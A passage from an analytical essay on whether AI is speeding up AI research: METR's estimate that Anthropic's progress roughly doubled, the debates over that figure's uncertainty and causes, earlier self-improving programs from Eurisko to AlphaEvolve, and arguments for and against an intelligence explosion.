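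The published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes a dataset of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. No model has taken every test, so the index uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* passes a test of difficulty *d* with probability

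1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))).

The model passes half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, and 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher. Two models that have never taken the same test can therefore share a scale, provided other models link their tests.

The analyst then plots ability against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR got a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

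The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Saturated benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Under the formula above, improving from 95% to 99% on a test counts for about ten times as much ability as improving from 50% to 54%, so when models pass nearly everything, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the estimate greatly.

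The ratio also depends on the baseline, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later period look faster than it was.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

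Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. Anthropic's own figures offer some support. The private version of its August risk report put the acceleration just below two, and METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied 1.97. But both estimates draw on the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

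### How much of it was AI

A doubled rate could have many causes, including more staff, more computing power or a good new idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judged that other causes besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, without AI assistance Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice.

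METR described the 80% as a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of this. The acceleration so far comes mainly from people working with AI.

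Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that part of the acceleration came from growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas. This is separate from the compute that trains the final model, so it may have grown faster even if training compute did not. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

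The calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. AI labour therefore explains 46% of the speed-up in the first case. AI arguably caused the rest indirectly, by making the extra compute worth buying. But the distinction matters for compounding, because better models alone don't supply the extra chips.

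### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working if METR is right that AI caused the doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms that make the same compute go further. The calculation assumes that researchers can speed up the multipliers but not the growth in training compute. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from the multipliers, three times their usual rate. If the multipliers normally supply two-thirds of progress, the required factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three,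 allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

In the second step, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress on multipliers is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, a two- to threefold speed-up in progress therefore requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Suppose, for illustration, that research normally gets 1.5 times as hard each year and that hiring and extra compute exactly offset this. At double speed, research gets 2.25 times as hard in a year, and AI has to make up the remaining factor of 1.5. This raises a requirement of 6.5, the middle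 of the four-to-nine range, to about ten. Cotra also estimates about tenfold, but calls her estimate very uncertain.

She means that each researcher would work ten times as fast, as if living through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not achieve this, because a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done per hour as one person.

The answer is sensitive to the second step. This table gives the labour speed-up needed for different weights on labour. Cotra uses 0.5 and Greenblatt uses 0.55.

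| Weight on labour | To double the rate for multipliers | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.67 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Cotra notes that her result fits surprisingly well with informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

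There is also reason to doubt a tenfold figure. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up of a fixed job requires AI to take over at least 90% of it, even if the AI works instantly. METR's tests in November suggest that important parts of research are still out of reach. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

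Researchers can partly get round this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. That would make the tenfold figure easier to reach, but each extra experiment would be less useful. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. Anyone who finds tenfold labour implausible can equally conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration, or that the acceleration was smaller.

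METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that directly measured the effect of AI on research. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two generations of AI, so the speed-up over working without AI would presumably be larger. But every attempt at optimizing running time gets a clear score, so the result may not carry over to research that is harder to score.

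### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised the METR team that produced it and others who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025, so progress was perhaps 50% faster. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer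 grow so quickly. The forecast was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its estimates in 2026, put growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined this strictly, as Anthropic valuing its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay called this very unlikely. Cotra's November figure is two and a half times Anthropic's.

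Anthropic's public estimates rose over the following months. In August the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for a later model gave about 1.7 times. METR's estimate reached 1.9 times when it added more recent internal models.

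If METR's central estimate is right, the forecasts were too low. However, the forecasts and the estimate measured different things, and METR said a figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, would not surprise it. When results from all developers are included, the gap between his forecast and the measurement almost disappears.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress: twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company warned that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed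 that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra's conclusion is less certain than the factor of two suggests, because METR's baseline is a 19-month average, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate, which would presumably be higher.

### A faster trend so far

A doubled rate does not by itself amount to a feedback regime, in which the rate would keep rising. METR's index could not easily have shown a continuing rise, because its method fits a straight line to each period and so assumes a constant rate within it. The single figure for the year since October 2025 is an average, so the rate could have been rising, level or falling by the end.

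The data are evidence against a third possibility, a one-time jump. The unreleased models that came after Mythos also lie above the old trend line, which makes a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up on an otherwise unchanged trend, which would be a level gain.

The research group Epoch AI had already tested for compounding in earlier data. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which steepens over time, as progress would if each gain sped up the next. Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted them best. Epoch attributes the change to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning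 to work through a problem before answering. On this evidence, a new technique had moved progress onto a faster but still linear trend.

METR's report is partial evidence against the suggestion that the same thing happened again. Its baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes the first generations of reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain a further rise after that date. The report doesn't establish how much of the rise came from more of the same kind of training, which could be among the late-2025 causes that METR didn't name. METR also did not publish a comparison of curves like Epoch's for the months since.

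Six weeks before METR published, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued against compounding gains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This puts the feedback factor *f* at between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds 11–25% to any initial gain. He argued that progress gets harder as it goes, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data might change his mind.

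METR's measurement provides some of that data and bears on the claim of acceleration at one company, at least up to a doubling. It does not measure the strength of the feedback loop, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help calculate it. Naam and Cotra agree that AI's help has to keep growing to maintain a given pace, but they disagree about whether it will grow faster than that pace requires.

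Cunningham and colleagues calculated an *f* of about 0.6 from a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points on the index. A tenfold rise over the same 16 points would give about 0.96, close to the threshold. But Claude has improved since they wrote, and if the tenfold gain came over 24 points, *f* would be about 0.64. Tripling the labour estimate, or counting only the part that ends up as useful research, can move the result across most of the disputed range.

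Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the self-improvement loop into three stages: better models produce more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson, who had studied the chance of an intelligence explosion before the report, thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. A shortage of compute for experiments could limit the second stage. He argues that extra labour has doubled progress without hitting that limit, which rules out the view that labour is almost useless without more compute. Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic may have raised research compute at the same time weakens this inference. Davidson changed his view of the third stage only a little.

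He concluded that compounding "still could go either way" and that compute might become the bottleneck later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but the details are redacted. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on the condition, which another year of data would test. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice the old rate in October 2027, progress has become faster but is not compounding. A rate three or four times the old one, after accounting for research compute, would be the first measured sign of a feedback loop.

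## Why the gains stayed ordinary

Anthropic's doubled rate is the only measured change in the overall pace of AI progress that anyone has credited mostly to AI. Several earlier programs worked well, but none produced a comparable measured change. The table compares the main cases.

| Program | Work it took over | Who set the search space | Cost of testing | Did the improver change? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
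| Eurisko | Heuristics, fleets, circuits | Lenat, with small additions by the program | 8 minutes a battle, plus Lenat's regular reviews | Partly: new heuristics, same control loops | Two tournament wins |
| Architecture search (2016) | Network layout | People | About 1.75 GPU-days a candidate | Only within a run | 3.65% error, against 3.74% for the closest human design |
| AlphaGo's tuner | A few settings at a time | People | 50 games a candidate | No | Win rate up from 50% to about 64% |
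| AutoML-Zero | A small learning algorithm | People | Under a millisecond a program | No | 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for a simple network |
| Self-trained optimizers (2021) | Update rule | People | Ten days on 500,000 cores in all | Yes | Beat tuned Adam on familiar kinds of task |
| VeLO (2022) | Update rule | People | 4,000 TPU-months in all | No: it could not train its own design | Large on small tasks, unclear on an outside benchmark |
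| Lion | Update rule | People | Up to 20 minutes a candidate | No | Up to 5 times less compute for some image models, little for language models |
| AlphaChip | Placing memory blocks | People | Quick estimates in place of hours of evaluation | It learned from chip to chip | Shorter wires, by a disputed margin |
| AlphaEvolve | Selected kernels and circuits | People, for each problem | Running the code | Slightly, through Gemini | 1% off Gemini's training time |
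| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | People | About $350 an agent | Yes, except the language model | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | People | Far more than writing the change | Not in the main run | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 |
| Claude at Anthropic | Most coding, some research | People and models | Experiments and training runs | Yes, with each new model | Progress about twice as fast |

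### Does the improver change?

In October 2026 Luo and colleagues proposed a strict test for recursion. They distinguish the learner, which does a task, from the learning procedure, which decides what experience to collect, how to judge it and how to update the learner. The improver, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a program, revises that procedure. A method is recursive only if the improver gets better because of its earlier revisions and then helps produce its own next improvement.

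Each of these conditions needs a controlled comparison. Suppose an improver writes training recipes, and learners trained with them succeed on 60% of new tasks. It studies which recipes worked, and its next ones give 65%. If nothing else changed, it meets the first condition. It then revises itself, and the new version's recipes give 70%. The improver might have reached 70% without the lessons from its earlier work, so the researchers take the 65% version again and have it revise itself without them. If that gives 67%, the improver meets the second condition, because 70% is higher than both 65% and 67%.

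Most of the programs fail at the first step, because their gains did not improve the method that produced them. AlphaGo's tuner and the searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion worked the same way after every success as before it. In architecture search, the controller learned from each batch of candidates, but the rule that trained it stayed fixed. Luo and colleagues count the controller as a learned part of the procedure because it edited networks and not the way networks learn. AlphaChip got better at placing blocks with each chip, but no better at training systems that design chips. Learned optimizers usually fail for the same reason, since people wrote the outer loop that trains them.

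The optimizers that trained each other in 2021 are harder to dismiss, but nobody ran the control that would show how much their self-improvement contributed to the gains. Nobody ran one for Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics either. A Gödel machine would meet the test by design, but nobody has been able to run one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the best evidence among the self-editing agents because its developers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and that version gained less. In Luo and colleagues' terms, this comparison shows that revising the improver helped, but it doesn't show which lessons produced the extra gain.

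At Anthropic the improver is a mixture of people and models. Each new Claude takes over work from the last, so part of the improver changes. But Anthropic was also hiring and its staff were learning, and Luo and colleagues don't count a designer's growing expertise as recursion by the system. In METR's pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer Claude as with an older one. Nobody has published anything like a test in which an older and a newer Claude each help build a successor with the same staff and computing power.

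The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that changing the improver isn't enough for acceleration. The feedback factor can be above zero but still far below one, and several things kept it there.

### A small share of the work

AlphaEvolve is the clearest example. It sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, but the kernel it improved took only about 4 or 5% of the training time.

The earlier programs also tended to work on parts of AI that may not have mattered most. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) groups architecture search and AlphaEvolve among methods that can change a model's structure, objective and code but not its training data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better data probably accounted for most of recent software progress. The essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six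 years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient to train, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Meanwhile, companies have spent billions of dollars on filtering, buying and generating training data.

The case that data drives progress is incomplete. Some of the estimates in the essay try to exclude models trained on other models' output, and they still show very fast progress. But if architecture accounts for, say, a tenth of progress, a program that doubled the pace of architecture research would speed up overall progress by only 10%.

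### An improver that stayed fixed

AlphaGo's tuner improved AlphaGo but never itself, though it met nearly every other condition for compounding gains. A fixed improver has a feedback factor of zero however large its gains are, so the tuning raised AlphaGo's performance without speeding up later improvement.

In most of these families of programs, the systems that produced improvements got better because people improved them. For example, researchers greatly reduced the compute needed for architecture search and learned optimizers. If there was a recursive system, it was the research community, which used each program as a tool and then built the next.

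### The price of a reliable test

An automated search is limited by the accuracy of its tests, and in AI, tests that use little compute are often wrong. In the search for Lion, for example, some programs did well only on small models. The opposite mistake, rejecting a method that would help larger models, is harder to notice. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew and it became a crucial optimization. An automated search that used small models would have rejected it.

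The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of training computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports training old and new designs at several sizes. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that many. Today's largest training runs use many orders of magnitude more.

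Reliable tests therefore need a lot of compute. Whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from AI companies' spending and gets opposite answers depending on how compute is measured. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a falling share of their budgets on wages. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies replaced labour with compute, and σ is about 2.6. But the experiments that matter may be ones close to the size of the largest models, and the price of one of those rose faster than wages. In that case, the falling wage share means that companies kept paying for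 experiments that labour could not replace, and σ comes out at −0.1, which is effectively zero because the model doesn't allow negative values. Whitfill and Wu caution that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up training over time and that their data treat all researchers as equally good.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a value in between. Let *L* be research labour and *K* research compute, each set to 1 today. With equal weights, the rate of progress is

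(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83. If compute stays at 1, tenfold labour speeds up progress 2.8 times and hundredfold labour 6 times. As labour grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. The essay gives this ceiling as about 30. That would allow substantial acceleration, but if σ were zero, more labour alone would bring no gain. The published estimates don't establish whether the true σ is closer to 0.83 or to zero.

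The older programs had even less to gain than either figure implies, because they made it easier to propose candidates, which were seldom scarce. In the 2016 architecture search, nearly all the compute went into training the proposed networks.

### Diminishing returns inside a fixed search space

Architecture search is the clearest example of this. In the search space that DARTS uses, a network drawn at random would on average be only about half a percentage point less accurate than the best of the 214 that Yang and colleagues trained. More searching in that space therefore couldn't improve accuracy much, and larger gains would have required a different space.

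The 2016 search could choose from about 6 × 10¹⁶ recurrent cells, but none was a transformer, which a group at Google introduced the following year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain at the size of 2023's models, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest comes from a change in how much training data to use for a model of a given size. A tuning program could have proposed that change, but only large training runs would have confirmed it.

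Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing new concepts, as opposed to recombining old ones, the vocabulary gap. They consider a new concept worth having if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than the length needed to state it, and if it makes it possible to solve some problems that were beyond any practical search. Lenat's redesigned notation for heuristics did something like this for Eurisko. Cao and Yang mention one program that does it on its own, DreamCoder, which writes small programs and turns recurring fragments into functions that it reuses on later tasks. But people chose DreamCoder's tasks and its test, and it works in a narrow area.

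Progress gets harder even for people, who can change the search space whenever they like. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of around 7% a year. In a field like that, a tool that gives every researcher a one-time 10% productivity gain offsets less than a year and a half of the rising difficulty.

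### Could anyone have seen a break?

The argument so far has assumed that the gains were ordinary because nobody saw an acceleration, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best-known series of measurements is in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained successive image-recognition networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times less computation. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, and the improvement was surprisingly regular.

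The last network in the series is EfficientNet, whose smallest version came out of architecture search, so some of the 44-fold gain came from one of the programs that supposedly had no visible effect. It's hard to say how much. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if Hernandez and Brown had counted only those 62, the total gain would have been 30-fold. A search that made the final network almost one and a half times as efficient would therefore have changed the total no more than the choice of baseline did, and would have shortened the doubling time by less than two months.

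A steady trend is also weak evidence about what would have happened without the tools. If ideas get harder to find, a constant rate of progress takes growing effort, and software that tunes and searches is part of that effort. Without it, progress might have slowed.

Some gains could not have appeared in a series that tracks algorithmic progress. Such a series counts the arithmetic needed to reach a given performance, and a faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about all hardware-specific optimization. As chips get faster and training spreads over more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips busy, so from outside, their success looks like no change. Measures of algorithmic progress therefore miss both better chip layouts and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

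Newer estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts algorithmic progress among the best models at about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and lists published intervals that run from 1.1 to 300. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long. Part of the measured progress may come from scale. If the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, training bigger models raises measured efficiency without any new idea.

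If one of the programs had permanently sped up algorithmic progress by 10%, efficiency would have risen 3.35-fold a year instead of threefold. After five years, the field would have been 1.7 times as efficient as without the speedup. Published estimates of the efficiency gain in a single year differ by more than a factor of 1.7.

Large changes in the rate of progress show up in the data. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. Hernandez and Brown's series is so regular that a lasting doubling of the rate between 2012 and 2019 would probably have stood out. A large acceleration is therefore fairly unlikely to have been missed, but gains of 10% or so could have gone unnoticed.

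The room for such gains depends on what drove the trend. Genewein and colleagues attribute it mostly to many small changes of the sort a search can find. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, all the other innovations it tested together account for less than 14% of the logarithmic gain, or at most a factor of four in a total gain of about 20,000-fold. But the 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated from training runs about a hundred thousand times smaller, and the experiments didn't cover improvements made after a model's initial training.

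### What the agents of 2026 have changed

Frontier laboratories have removed the fixed improver more clearly than any other obstacle. When Anthropic finishes a better Claude, its researchers use it for their next experiments, so the gains reach the improver within weeks. Most research on self-editing agents still relies on a fixed improver, because the underlying language model stays frozen. Sometimes the editor is frozen too, as in AIDE²'s main run.

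The automated share has grown a great deal, from a single step such as choosing a layout to most of the code at Anthropic. It is less clear how much of the whole this covers, because the parts that are hard to automate are the ones without a clear score. Anthropic has begun to publish its own figures for this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to measure how much of the company's research AI does and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators check the numbers.

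Agents also search a much wider space, since they can rewrite any line of a training script instead of choosing among 13 operations in a cell. The strongest models have closed most of the gap to a human record in optimizer design, but that record reflects what people had already found. In Owen and Bye's test, frontier models came nowhere near matching a human technique they had not seen. Cao and Yang cite similar findings about ideas for research papers, which tend to recombine a few existing ones. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

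Of the limits on past programs, the need for expensive evaluation has changed least, and it matters more now that experiments are easier to propose. Agents can set up experiments that researchers used to skip, and each one needs compute. This is the basis of Tadepalli's objection that AI labour explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments is right, a shortage of chips would delay tests of even Claude's best ideas.

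## Whether the record is evidence about a future feedback loop

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion point to half a century of programs that improved some part of AI without setting off compounding progress, and they expect the same of the next one. Their opponents reply that none of those programs could do enough of the research for its gains to compound, so the record is weak evidence about a system that could.

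### The bootstrap fallacy

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Hall (2007) reviewed the results in *Self-improving AI*. By then, many AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program that tried it had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their designers had fixed, while more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Hall thought AM and Eurisko had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Genetic programming, which evolves code, later stalled in the same way.

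Hall also gave a theoretical reason to expect such ceilings. A learner has to favour some explanations over others before it sees any data. A strong preference lets it learn quickly, but only on problems that suit the preference. The 2016 architecture search, which could choose only among recurrent cells, is an example.

Even so, Hall rejected the conclusion, arguing that the evidence for a bootstrap fallacy came mostly from minds and programs below the level at which open-ended improvement becomes possible. His main counterexample was science. A single scientist can get stuck in one way of thinking, but a community tries many and keeps those that work, and Hall saw no limit to what it could learn. He concluded that unlimited feedback would need a community of AI systems as capable as research scientists, which was far beyond anything in the record he reviewed.

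Hall's one forecast from the record turned out badly. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI in 2007, so he expected the first human-level systems to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. By 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Hall had extrapolated from the methods of his time, and the language models that came later were unusually good at programming.

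El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made the sceptical case with more confidence. El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that so long an absence should make people more sceptical. The two charts supporting the argument add little to it. One shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of training compute, using a formula that converts compute smoothly into performance. The line would therefore have been smooth even if AI had been speeding up research.

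The other chart compares annual spending on research and development, which rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any test have to shrink as models approach its maximum score.

The remaining evidence is that nobody has seen gains compound. Its weight depends on how many of those sixty years included a real test, and for most of them no program could do any substantial part of AI research.

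### Bottlenecks and toolmakers

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued that self-improving systems are all around us, such as robots that build better robots and scientific knowledge that helps produce more knowledge. None of them explodes, he wrote, because when one part improves quickly, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Chollet considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI and judged its progress to be linear. He thought physics, for example, had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He had made much the same argument in 2012 in *The Singularity is not coming*. Yudkowsky's response for MIRI, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes the 2017 essay at length.

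Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has plenty of bottlenecks and has still grown exponentially, because people find ways around them. That refutes the claim that systems with bottlenecks can't grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that their growth accelerates. Algorithmic progress in AI was already exponential, at a steady threefold a year, and that rate is the baseline for detecting a feedback loop.

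Hall and Chollet both took science as their model of a self-improving system, but Hall saw an exponential trend and Chollet a linear one. Ord explains that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but every 100 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so their odds have improved exponentially. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware produce only linear gains. That argument also depends on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

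Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is easier to test. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but use ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up about 50 times. Greenblatt's later formula, with a weight of 0.55 on labour, gives 1,000^0.55, or about 45. METR's assessment also counts against Chollet. If AI assistance accounted for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, then a shortage of research labour had been holding the company back. Tadepalli's correction for experiment compute reduces that effect but doesn't remove it.

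*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson, an economist, argued from the history of tools. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which would develop a set of tools for improving one another, keep them secret, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He granted that tools help improve other tools, but said that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in all of history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

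Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that conditions for a takeoff could hardly have been better. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Architecture search and learned optimizers fit this explanation well, since many different groups of researchers reduced the computation they require.

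Hanson disputed the idea that one small team or one machine could race ahead of everyone else, but he did not argue that growth could never speed up. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he presented history as a series of abrupt transitions and suggested that human-level machine intelligence could cause another. Engelbart's story is therefore good evidence against a lone program taking off, but weaker evidence about a large laboratory, where many researchers and AI agents can together supply thousands of small insights.

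### Why Eurisko may not count

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, since it could change even the rules that changed its rules. Yet its progress stalled. He attributed this to its changes being either random or the product of simple rules, and to its lack of the "insight" that lets people skip most of a search. On his account, a program gains little from access to its own code unless it can find good changes to make.

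His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can now try 20% more optimizations in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain approaches 25%. This is a feedback factor of 0.2, which multiplies the first gain by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he made the same argument about Engelbart, whose tools, he said, did not speed up his engineering enough to produce the next round of tools.

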